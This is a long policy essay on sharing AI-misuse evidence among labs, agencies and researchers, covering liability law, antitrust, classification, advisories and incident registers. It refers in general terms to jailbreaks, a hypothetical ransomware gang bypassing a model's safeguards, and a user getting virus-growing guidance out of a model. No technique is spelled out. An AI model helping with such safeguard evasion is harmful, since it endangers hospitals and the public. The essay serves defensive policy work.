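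A US Treasury office already rewrites intelligence about cyber threats to the financial sector in unclassified form and sends it to banks, according to the Intelligence Community's Office of Inspector General. CISA had less success sharing classified material. It gave 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures to a small number of infrastructure companies in 2023 and none in 2024, because it had decided that the results didn't justify the cost of the technology and staff.

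To encourage contributions, the government would have to give labs something in return for each case they submit. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) sent government indicators to every participant, whether or not they contributed. An agency could instead check the accounts in a lab's submission against what it knows and tell the lab whether a foreign intelligence service was behind them, so only labs that contributed would get an answer.

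Researchers would need a different way to contribute, and an exchange could count their analysis. A researcher who compared cases from all four labs might find a common weakness, a finding worth 1 to each lab. A case from one lab is worth more than that to each of the others, but no lab could easily make the comparison itself because its rivals wouldn't let it see their files.

Researchers also find jailbreaks. According to Longpre and colleagues, many of these end up on social media, partly because researchers are unsure where to report them. If an exchange offered researchers access to real cases in return for confidential reports, more of them might go to the labs first.

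No AI exchange has tried this, but the researchers who used Twitter's propaganda archive did useful work that Twitter hadn't done itself.

The labs shouldn't decide whose analysis counts as a contribution, because they could reward flattering studies and cut off researchers who found embarrassing failures. The exchange's staff could agree on a question with each researcher in advance and renew access if the researcher answered it competently, even if the answer made a member look bad.

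## Whether legal protection brings evidence out

Even a lab that wants to share a case has to get it past its own lawyers. Suppose a ransomware gang used a lab's model to break into a hospital, and the lab's investigators have written a frank account of how the gang got around the safeguards. They want to send it to other labs, to the cybersecurity agency CISA and to a university team that studies jailbreaks. A lawyer who reads the draft could raise six objections:

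- The hospital and its patients might sue for negligence, and the account would help them show that the lab had missed warning signs.
- A regulator might use it as the basis for a fine.
- It quotes private conversations, and people who appear in them could bring privacy claims.
- Courts normally let a company keep legal advice and documents prepared for a lawsuit from the other side. The lab could lose this protection, known as privilege, by showing the documents to outsiders.
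- It explains how the lab's filters work, which is a trade secret only while the lab keeps it secret.
- Competitors who exchange information may face accusations of collusion. In the United States, customers who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their losses.

The lawyer doesn't have to think that any of these claims would succeed to advise against sharing.

Companies had the same fears about reporting ordinary cyberattacks. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to encourage companies to share information they had withheld for fear of litigation (Data Protection Report, 2025). News reports often call the law "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency also known as CISA.

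### What the 2015 sharing law protects

The law, as written in the U.S. Code, lets any company or other non-federal body share "cyber threat indicators" with any other, or with the federal government, for a cybersecurity purpose. They may also share defensive measures, such as a rule for detecting a piece of malware. Sharing is voluntary, and a company that receives a warning has no new duty to act on it.

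| The lawyer's fear | What the law offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Nobody can sue a company for sharing an indicator in the way the law allows | The hospital can still sue over the attack |
| Regulators | Governments can't use shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities | They can use them to help write cybersecurity rules, and can investigate with other evidence |
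| Privacy | The shield applies if the company first removes personal data that it knows is unrelated to the threat | Personal data directly related to the threat can stay in |
| Privilege | Giving indicators to the federal government doesn't waive privilege | The law makes no such promise about giving them to companies or researchers |
| Trade secrets | Agencies must withhold indicators from public-records requests | Other companies have to respect the sender's restrictions, but the sender has to set them |
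| Antitrust | Companies can exchange indicators and help each other investigate | The exemption doesn't permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists or competitive plans |

The law doesn't limit recipients to companies and agencies. A lab has the same protection from lawsuits when it sends indicators to a university team as when it sends them to a rival. Fear of lawsuits over sharing is therefore a weak reason to leave researchers out of these exchanges, though the lab might still worry about legal privilege.

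When a company shares evidence with the federal government, its protection from lawsuits depends on the channel it uses. Under the U.S. Code, companies that share electronically generally have to use a process run by the Department of Homeland Security. The president can approve a second channel at another agency, but not at the Defense Department or the National Security Agency. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is supposed to build an early-warning system for AI labs. If it ran inside the Pentagon, labs that sent reports through it might not get this protection.

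Another clause in the U.S. Code limits how agencies can reward labs that contribute, because it bars them from sharing their own indicators only with companies that supply theirs. An agency that wanted to check accounts against secret intelligence only for labs that had submitted a case would have to design the service around this limit or find a different legal basis.

### Which AI evidence counts

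All of this protection depends on whether the evidence is a cyber threat indicator. Pillsbury's *Cyber Threat Indicator*, a law firm's summary, quotes the first part of the definition, which covers information "necessary to describe or identify" things such as an attacker's reconnaissance, a flaw in a system's security or a method of defeating a security control. A bill text held by the Cyber Policy Portal also lists the servers that attackers use to control malware, the harm an incident caused, and other attributes of a cybersecurity threat.

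The U.S. Code (2020) narrows this protection a lot by defining a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information in it. The definition excludes speech protected by the First Amendment and actions that only break a consumer service's terms.

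In the hospital case, the gang's domains and file hashes clearly qualify. Its email address and payment details probably do too, because they help identify the attackers. The jailbreak should also qualify, as part of the method used to attack the hospital's computers.

The full transcript is harder to bring under the law, which covers only information necessary to describe the threat. A careful lawyer would cut the transcript down to the prompts and commands that did the damage, removing the refused requests and failed attempts, which a safety researcher needs to work out where the safeguards held. The case for covering an estimate of how much faster the gang worked with AI is even weaker, since nobody needs it to recognise or stop the attack.

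Now suppose a user persuades a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The transcript may be far more alarming than anything in the hospital case, but nobody has attacked a computer. A lab could argue that the model's training to refuse is a security control and that the user defeated it. That argument is weak, because the refusal protects people, not an information system. The law mentions weapons of mass destruction only in a list of purposes for which the government can use indicators it has already received, so that clause doesn't protect a lab that sends in the transcript.

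The 2015 law lets companies share indicators "notwithstanding any other provision of law". That override doesn't cover evidence outside the definition of an indicator, so the lab has to check such evidence against every privacy statute, contract and export control that might apply. The law therefore helps labs least with biology, which is where Hersman wanted a government hub to start.

Propaganda and romance scams have the same problem, since they deceive people without necessarily attacking a computer. A phishing message that steals a password would count.

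It is less clear whether the law covers distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. Copying that only breaks the terms of service may not count as a cybersecurity threat under the law, although that exclusion applies to consumer terms and many copiers use business accounts. Michael Daniel, the former White House cyber coordinator, leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but he wanted Congress to add distillation.

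CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) argues that companies share less because they aren't sure which AI problems the law covers. The Department of Homeland Security's November 2025 guidance on the law didn't mention AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly exchanged information about distillation anyway, so unclear coverage evidently doesn't stop labs from sharing when they are the victims.

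### What happened when the law lapsed

Congress set the law to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). These lapses are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on legal protection. If companies share mainly because the law protects them, they should have shared much less during them.

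Some people expected information sharing to fall sharply. CNAS quotes a legislative staffer's estimate of "maybe an 80 to 90 percent reduction in cyber threat information flows". The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) warned that companies might become less willing to share, and that the market for providing cybersecurity services to other companies might collapse.

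The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025) quotes Nick Andersen, the senior CISA official, as saying about a month into the first lapse that sharing between government and industry was "holding steady". Nearly a year later, Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal. Both men wanted Congress to renew the law, so they had good reason to point out a decline. They would surely have noticed if 80 percent of the information had disappeared.

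Neither gave figures, though, so a smaller drop is possible. The effect of the lapse itself would also be hard to measure, because the first one coincided with a government shutdown and came after deep staff cuts at CISA. The government kept its automated sharing platform running, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) had reported it would. But one company supplied most of the platform's indicators in 2024, so if it left its feed on, the total could have looked normal even if many others had stopped.

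Companies also had reasons to expect no legal trouble for sharing during the gap. Within weeks, senators had proposed a renewal that would retroactively protect it. The extension that President Trump signed in February 2026 applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Existing contracts also stayed in force. The lapses therefore show how established partners behave when protection disappears briefly and will probably return, but not whether companies would start sharing without it.

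AI labs are much closer to the second situation. Daniel thought the law's uncertain status might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Nobody can count exchanges that never began or reports that a lawyer stopped, and Andersen could see only what companies sent.

The evidence from before the lapses is mixed too. CNAS illustrates the harm of legal fears with a case from May 2000, when a financial-sector information-sharing body learned of the ILOVEYOU computer virus hours before the government did and didn't directly alert the relevant agencies. But CNAS doesn't show that legal fears were the reason. It also credits the 2015 law with the growth of ISACs, but much of the growth of the banks' FS-ISAC came before the law, and its chief largely credited bank regulators for that growth.

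Legal protection wasn't enough to make companies contribute. The law was fully in force in 2017 and 2018, but hardly any participants in the government's automated platform shared indicators with CISA in those years.

According to Bureaucracy Times, experts consulted for GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, still named uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. They may well be right. But a company that wants to avoid embarrassment can also blame the law, so surveys of companies' reasons will probably overstate the importance of legal fears.

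Legal protection seems to help companies that already want to share, and a lab's lawyers will find it easier to approve sharing a list of malicious domains when the law is in force. The law's lapses provide no evidence that protection would persuade a lab to share an account of its own failure.

### The fight over renewal

The law has survived on short extensions because Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked any long-term renewal over a dispute that has little to do with cyberattacks. He wants an amendment to stop federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, and told Roll Call that it would outlaw "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters" for that purpose. He objects especially to CISA's work during the Biden administration on posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. According to CNAS, he has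 also sought to remove the law's liability protections.

Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency. Peters is partly right, because the law doesn't authorise officials to pressure social media companies, and its definition of a threat excludes protected speech. But Paul's concern would become much more relevant if Congress widened the law to cover AI misuse in general. Labs could then send the government records of political propaganda, including some written by Americans who have a right to publish it. Officials who read those records might start telling labs what their models shouldn't write. A wider law would need some protection against that, though Paul's amendment may not be the right one.

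Most others want the law renewed quickly. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups had asked Congress to put a ten-year extension into the annual defence bill. Only the House version included one. The Trump administration also wants a straightforward extension. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal of the current text, so that lawmakers have time to write definitions for AI.

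The law was due to end on 11 December 2026. On 8 December, House leaders introduced a stopgap bill that would extend it again and fund the government until 19 March, but Congress had not yet passed the bill. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Paul will soon lose the committee chair because Democrats won control of the Senate. His expected successor, Maggie Hassan, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

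According to EconoTimes, the White House's AI task force discussed in November how infrastructure operators could report without worrying about legal consequences. The task force didn't adopt any new protection.

### Antitrust

The 2015 law's antitrust exemption covers exchanges about cyberattacks, but AI labs want to discuss much more with each other. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

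The subscribers' suit is about an alleged agreement to slow down, not about sharing misuse evidence. Such an agreement could leave customers with worse products, which is the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. Telling a rival about a ransomware gang does customers no harm. But the suit could still make labs more cautious, because if it goes ahead, the subscribers' lawyers will probably ask for records of contacts between the companies, including their safety exchanges.

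Some exchanges of misuse evidence carry more antitrust risk. If several labs agree to ban the same customer, the customer could call it a boycott. A long list of suspicious accounts might look like a customer list. A warning that an unreleased model is unexpectedly good at hacking reveals something about the lab's plans to competitors. Labs can reduce these risks by deciding separately whether to ban someone, sharing only accounts with evidence of misuse, and keeping prices and launch dates out of the discussion.

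In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators gave similar guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, the year before Congress passed the cybersecurity information-sharing law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. When the law lapsed, a legal article on Mondaq referred companies to that statement.

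Similar guidance on AI misuse would probably satisfy most labs' lawyers about routine cases. It wouldn't bind private plaintiffs like the subscribers who sued in September. An exemption from Congress could stop such suits, but a broad one might also protect agreements that customers have good reason to challenge.

### Findings that nobody writes down

Legal protection for sharing evidence comes too late if lawyers have already kept investigators from recording what went wrong. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often run the response to a breach to give the company a better chance of keeping the findings from people who sue. To protect that secrecy, lawyers often restrict who can see the investigators'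 conclusions and tell investigators not to recommend improvements. Some ask them not to write a report at all.

Court decisions give lawyers reason to be careful about sharing investigation reports. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, the security firm Mandiant investigated under the direction of the bank's lawyers. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing. The bank had shared it with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant, which helped persuade the judge that it served ordinary business purposes as well as legal ones. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that sharing a report more widely makes it harder to keep out of court.

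An AI lab's lawyers could give the same advice. The transcripts and server logs would probably still exist, because computers record them automatically. Nobody would have written down which warnings the staff missed, why the filter failed or how much the model had helped. Outside researchers would need the logs to work this out, and would lack the staff's knowledge of the system.

The 2015 law preserves privilege only for indicators and defensive measures that a company gives to the federal government. If a lab sent its investigators' full analysis to a university team, it could lose the right to keep that analysis out of court.

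### Who loses from a shield

Victims may have the most to lose from stronger protection. An agency that receives an indicator under the 2015 law must withhold it from the public, so a journalist who asks what a lab reported about the hospital attack would get nothing. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the public learned of ChatGPT's failure only when a journalist published some of the conversations. If a law had barred from court every record that OpenAI shared with officials, relatives might have had to argue their case without the most important evidence.

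Lawsuits also encourage labs to prevent harm, because a lab that may have to compensate victims for some of their losses has more reason to pay for better safeguards. A legal shield that covered the lab's negligence would remove this incentive in exchange for information about the negligence.

Supporters of a shield can point out that victims lose nothing when it protects an analysis that a lab prepares specially for an exchange, because the lab wouldn't otherwise have written it. But transcripts and logs exist anyway. If sharing a record made it unavailable to courts, a lab could hide its worst evidence by sharing it.

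A 2005 US law on patient safety lets hospitals send analyses of their mistakes to patient safety organisations and makes those analyses privileged. The patient's medical record isn't privileged, so a patient who sues can still get it. An AI law could similarly protect an analysis written for an exchange while leaving the transcripts, logs and account records available to courts. This would let investigators write frankly without taking existing evidence away from victims.

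A victim has to know that a lab's model was involved before asking for the logs. A hospital may know that a gang attacked it but not which lab's model the gang used. Congress could address this by giving a lab legal protection only if it tells any victims it can identify that its model was used.

Aviation goes further and waives some punishment. A US pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can report it to NASA within ten days. NASA removes the names and adds reports to a database that anyone can search. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, can still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they had no violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes don't qualify, and the programme doesn't stop anyone from suing.

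It helps that NASA receives the reports, because NASA can't punish pilots. The searchable database also gives researchers far more than the 2015 law does. But pilots mainly fear losing their licences, and the FAA can promise not to take them away. A lab fears fines, but it fears lawsuits and bad publicity at least as much, and no regulator can promise to prevent those. A state regulator could still waive the fine for a safeguard failure that a lab reported promptly, unless managers had ignored warnings from staff.

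The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents and publishes its conclusions, but plaintiffs can't use its reports as evidence in a suit for damages. They can use the facts its investigators gathered, but have to prove who was at fault with their own experts. An independent body could handle the most serious AI misuse cases in the same way, and researchers would get a full written explanation without needing special access. The body would need the power to demand a lab's records, so a purely voluntary scheme wouldn't work.

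For the hospital case, the patient-safety approach would be the easiest to add to the 2015 law. Congress would have to protect the lab's written analysis when the lab shares it with other labs and vetted researchers as well as the government, and extend the law's definition beyond cyberattacks to cover biology cases. The lab would tell the hospital that the gang had used its model and would keep the logs in case a court requested them. The lab could still lose the hospital's lawsuit, so its lawyers might advise against sharing even with these protections.

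## Whether secret intelligence can be released in usable form

Intelligence agencies classify much of what they know about AI misuse, and their staff can go to prison for passing it to someone unauthorised. Legal protection can help labs share what they know, but it doesn't lift these restrictions. Hersman, who proposed the fusion centre, expects knowledge of how hostile actors use AI to stay behind "highly classified walls".

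Suppose a US agency is listening to a foreign hacking group's phone calls. It learns that the group uses an American chatbot to write malware for attacking power grids and buys its accounts from one reseller. The lab that makes the chatbot could probably find the accounts quickly if it had the reseller's name. A safety researcher wouldn't need the name but would want to know how the group got the chatbot to help.

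If only four people in the group know which reseller they use and the reseller's name appears in public, they will suspect that someone is listening and change phones. The agency would then lose whatever else the calls might have revealed. If the tip came from an informant, the group might work out who it was. The agency may also want the accounts left open for a while to see what the group is preparing. And if an allied intelligence service recorded the calls, the Americans may have promised not to pass anything on without that service's consent.

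### Why agencies classify too much

Those are good reasons for some secrecy. But officials who are unsure about a document are safer classifying it, because they risk prison for leaking secrets and are rarely punished for classifying too much, even though the rules allow agencies to punish both. The 9/11 Commission similarly found in 2004 that officials faced no penalty for failing to share information.

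Secrecy also spreads when people reuse classified information. An official makes an "original" decision when classifying a piece of information for the first time. Anyone who later uses that information in an email or report makes a "derivative" decision by carrying the marking over. In the 2015 fiscal year, agencies made 53,425 original decisions and 52.8 million derivative ones, according to the National Coalition for History. That is almost a thousand derivative decisions for each original one, so one overcautious decision can cause many later documents to be classified unnecessarily.

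Staff are supposed to follow written guides on what to classify. Inspectors found fault with eight of the nine guides they examined for the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the user's judgement. The office, part of the National Archives, calls over-classification a longstanding, systemic problem.

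Nobody has a reliable figure for how much material agencies over-classify. Inspectors found errors in 34 percent of the 161 classified documents they read, but the most common error was a missing list of sources, which has little to do with whether the document should have been secret. When a House subcommittee pressed a senior Pentagon official in 2004 to say how much was over-classified, she guessed about half.

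Appeals provide slightly better evidence. When an agency refuses to declassify a document, the person who asked can eventually appeal to an interagency panel. In the 2024 fiscal year, the panel ruled on 33 documents. It released 20 in full and six in part, and upheld the agency's refusal on the other seven. But people choose which refusals to appeal, and the documents included records about Laos in 1961 and the 1991 Gulf War. The results are therefore stronger evidence that agencies keep old secrets too long than that they classify too much in the first place.

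Companies have complained that the government's warnings about cyberattacks arrive late or say too little. In a 2010 survey by GAO, Congress's audit office, 98 percent of private-sector respondents expected timely, usable threat information from the government, but 27 percent said they were getting it. A decade later, most of the participants who gave feedback on the government's automated sharing platform still said its indicators lacked the background they needed. Secrecy can't explain all of these complaints, because the platform's indicators weren't classified.

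### Five ways to release intelligence

| Route | What reaches the recipient | May a researcher publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tear line | A short version of a secret report that leaves out how the agency knows | Yes, if the short version is unclassified and has no other restrictions |
| Joint public advisory | Names, methods and advice, sometimes with indicators | Yes |
| Clearance for lab staff | The secret report, or part of it, usually read in a secure room | No |
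| One-day briefing | A spoken account of one threat | No |
| Cleared outside researcher | Secret material relevant to an agreed study | Only after the government has reviewed the text |

**Tear lines** get their name from paper reports, whose readers could tear off the part below a line and pass it on. In the hacking example, the analyst would describe the phone calls above the line. The analyst might write below it that a foreign group is using American chatbots to write malware and buys its accounts from resellers. A lab would then know what kind of activity to look for but not which accounts to check.

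*Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets the rules for releasable versions of intelligence reports. The agency that wrote the report controls the wording. If another agency asks for a more useful version, it should normally get an answer within seven days, or within 24 hours if there is an immediate threat to Americans. The writing agency can refuse but has to explain why, and the requesting agency can take the dispute up to the Director of National Intelligence. These procedures are for agencies, so a lab or researcher would probably need an agency to ask on its behalf.

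The same directive lets agencies omit counterintelligence information, foreign governments' restricted material and "sensitive compartmented information" from tear lines. The last of these has extra access controls and often comes from intercepted communications. A report on foreign spies misusing a chatbot could easily fall into all three categories. The duty to write a useful tear line is therefore weakest in cases where a lab most needs the government's help.

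Joint advisories are public. Several agencies agree on a text that leaves out what they can't release. Each agency that supplied intelligence has to accept the wording, which takes time and tends to make the text vaguer.

**Clearances** let lab employees read much more. A government agency has to sponsor the employee, investigate their background and decide that they need the information for their work. This can be slow, although the Department of Homeland Security cut its backlog of clearances for state, local, tribal and private-sector staff by 60 percent in fiscal year 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. A cleared employee could learn the reseller's name but couldn't share it with an uncleared engineer. The employee would have to search the lab's records personally, or the agency would have to approve a version for the engineer, which again raises the problem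 of writing a good tear line.

One-day briefings avoid most of the wait for security clearances. In April 2013, while hackers were repeatedly knocking American banks' websites offline, the FBI gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances. The executives went to more than 40 FBI offices and joined a classified video conference about who was behind the attacks. Such a briefing can persuade a company to take a threat seriously, but attendees can remember only part of what they hear and can't repeat it to most of their colleagues.

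Outside researchers with security clearances could compare an agency's intelligence with a lab's transcripts, which nobody outside the two organisations can do now. The government would want to review anything they wrote before it was published, and it has enforced such reviews in court. In 1980 the Supreme Court let it collect the earnings from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, because he hadn't submitted the manuscript, even though the government didn't argue that the book revealed any secrets.

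Researchers with security clearances can still produce public work. JASON, a group of academic scientists with clearances, has advised the US government since 1960, and some of its reports are public. But a cleared researcher who concluded that an agency had missed a warning would have to send that conclusion to the government before publishing it. Reviewers are supposed to remove secrets and leave criticism alone, but the public couldn't see what they had cut.

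### The distillation advisory

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, accusing six Chinese companies of copying American models. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

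Much of the advisory is usable. The agencies explain that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers and sent requests through unofficial resellers known as "transfer stations". They recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. A small lab whose staff have no security clearances could start looking for these patterns the day it receives the advisory. The agencies marked the document TLP:CLEAR, so researchers can quote it freely.

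Outsiders can check a few of the claims against public dates, and one passage doesn't match them. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. It might have used the newer American models for later versions of V3, or someone may have combined findings from different periods.

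The accusation may still be true. The labs could check the dates and volumes against their own logs, which a researcher can't do. Even the labs may be unable to judge what the Chinese government knew, because that depends on intelligence.

The agencies advise labs to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copied answers are less useful. This could make independent research harder, because a researcher who opens a new account and sends thousands of test questions looks a lot like someone distilling the model. If the lab secretly gave that researcher worse answers, the study's results wouldn't reflect how the model normally behaves.

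### The cryptography findings

By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the government since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). The case shows how labs and the NSA release a finding they consider dangerous, although nobody had misused a model.

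On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations that run national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It described the labs' discoveries and existing worries about quantum computing as "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings rattled markets.

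Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and didn't affect the main US post-quantum standards. The two labs had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, exact timelines and the names of the affected algorithms.

A company could act on this by changing its encryption, which both labs said they would finish doing in the first half of 2027, but it couldn't tell which of its systems to change first. People the government had briefed knew more. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he couldn't give all the details but warned people about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve", the two most widely used families of public-key encryption. Tsai (2026) collected his remarks in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography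 Advisory*, along with a report that British officials had confirmed the discovery. That confirmation makes it less likely that the labs exaggerated, but the officials may have relied on what the Americans told them.

Mathematical claims are unusually easy to check, because anyone with the method can try it. The labs might be able to prove to cryptographers that the weakness is real without releasing the method, by solving a small public encryption puzzle much faster than known techniques allow. But attackers would also learn which kind of encryption to study, so the labs may have decided that the proof wasn't worth the risk.

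### The NSA's work with the labs

Outsiders know even less about the wider relationship between the NSA and the labs. On 8 December, the agency said it was helping labs defend against foreign spies, not slowing them down. The statement appeared to respond to reports that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research and that labs had paused their work under pressure from it, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The NSA didn't say whether it had asked for a pause, DiMolfetta noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026).

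VandeHei reported that the administration did ask, and that it was unclear whether every lab complied. He also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director had declined in August to say which companies were in the government's testing programme.

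The public therefore knows that the NSA and the labs cooperate, but not what each gives the other. The NSA may be telling labs which foreign service is behind a suspicious account, which is the exchange that supporters of a government hub want. If it only tests models and warns about spies, the hub's main benefit is still missing. The NSA could say which of these it does without identifying any source.

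### The secret testing framework

The government has also kept secret its voluntary framework for examining powerful models. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, but the White House wouldn't say who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the documents under freedom-of-information law and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) argued in the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that officials were deciding, without outside oversight, which companies could release products and which customers could use them.

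The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides then agreed to narrow the request, but in early November it emerged that officials had still refused to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

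*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal. The index lists 30 records, totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI labs about "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. An outsider can use the index to confirm the framework's existence, length and date, but not to learn what labs are asked to do under it.

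Officials said that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". They also cited the 2015 sharing law, which requires agencies to leave company-submitted cyber threat indicators out of public-records releases. That ground seems more plausible for the partner lists, which the government says it derived from companies' confidential customer lists, than for seven pages of the government's own policy. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the grounds.

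Parts of the framework may need to stay secret. If it lists exactly which hacking tasks a model has to complete before the NSA steps in, publishing that list could show a foreign intelligence service what the agency worries about and let a lab train its model to stay just below the threshold. Those risks don't explain why the government can't publish the procedure: who decides, how long they have, and how a lab can object.

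### Remedies and the agencies' replies

**Analysts could write for release from the start**, drafting the version for outsiders first and adding the secret details afterwards. US intelligence agencies adopted a similar principle in ODNI's *Write for Maximum Utility* (2008), and ODNI's *ICD 710* directs them to use the lowest appropriate classification, so another instruction probably wouldn't change much. It would be more useful to publish how many secret reports on AI misuse came with an unclassified tear line, and how long the labs waited for it.

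Agencies can reply that a foreign service may uncover a source by combining facts that look harmless separately. An analyst can't anticipate every combination. This is a strong reason to have someone who knows the source check the public version, but it does little to justify not writing one.

When agencies classify something, they choose a date for the secrecy to end. In the 2011 fiscal year, they set 70 percent of original decisions to last ten years or less, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). Ten years is far too long for most AI evidence, because a description of how hackers fooled a 2026 model will be of little use to anyone testing safeguards in 2036. Agencies could instead release descriptions of attack methods after six months unless a named official renewed the secrecy and gave a reason.

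Agencies object that an informant or a tapped phone may stay useful for decades. That justifies setting secrecy to expire much later for the source than for the method. Officials might also renew the secrecy of everything out of habit, so someone would have to review their reasons.

**AI misuse cases should have an independent reviewer.** The appeals panel already overrules agencies, but far too slowly for AI misuse. In the 2024 fiscal year it decided 14 appeals, closed another 44 and received 34 new ones, with about 1,200 waiting. At that rate it would need roughly 50 years to clear the queue. A reviewer for AI cases would need enough staff to meet deadlines like those for tear lines, and researchers and labs would need the right to request a review.

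Agencies will say that only the people running a source can judge the danger to it. The panel's record weakens this objection. Its members include representatives of the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence, and they still rejected at least part of the agency's position on 26 of 33 documents. But most AI cases would be much more recent than Laos or the Gulf War, so a reviewer should expect to side with the agencies more often. Agencies will also say that allies will share less if an outsider can release their material. This objection is easier to meet, because the reviewer's powers can exclude allies' material.

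**Publishing the method without the source** suits safety researchers best. The agencies respond that the method can itself reveal the source if only a few people know about it, as with the reseller in the hacking example.

A lab could sometimes get around this. The agency would give the reseller's name to a cleared employee, who would find the accounts in the lab's own records. The lab would then use only those records to describe how the group got the chatbot to help. Months later, it would include the case among many others in a regular threat report. A researcher could check the description against the transcripts without seeing any intelligence.

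The researcher still couldn't check who was behind the accounts, and readers might wrongly assume the lab's own monitoring found them. If the case went to court, the defendant would need a way to challenge how the investigation began. The lab should therefore disclose that a government tip led it to the accounts, unless that alone would warn the group that someone was listening.

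## What the CVE register shows about shared coordination

Even when labs, agencies and researchers release evidence, readers often can't tell whether two reports describe the same thing. The jailbreak in one company's threat report may be the one a researcher posted online a month earlier, but nothing in either document links them. Software security had the same problem in the 1990s, when each company's scanning tool used its own name for a flaw. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public register, addressed this by giving each known software flaw one identifier, such as CVE-2026-1731. The register dates from 1999, according to NIST, the US standards agency. MITRE runs it, and CISA and the Department of Homeland Security sponsor it.

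### From discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a way to take over a company's remote-support software.

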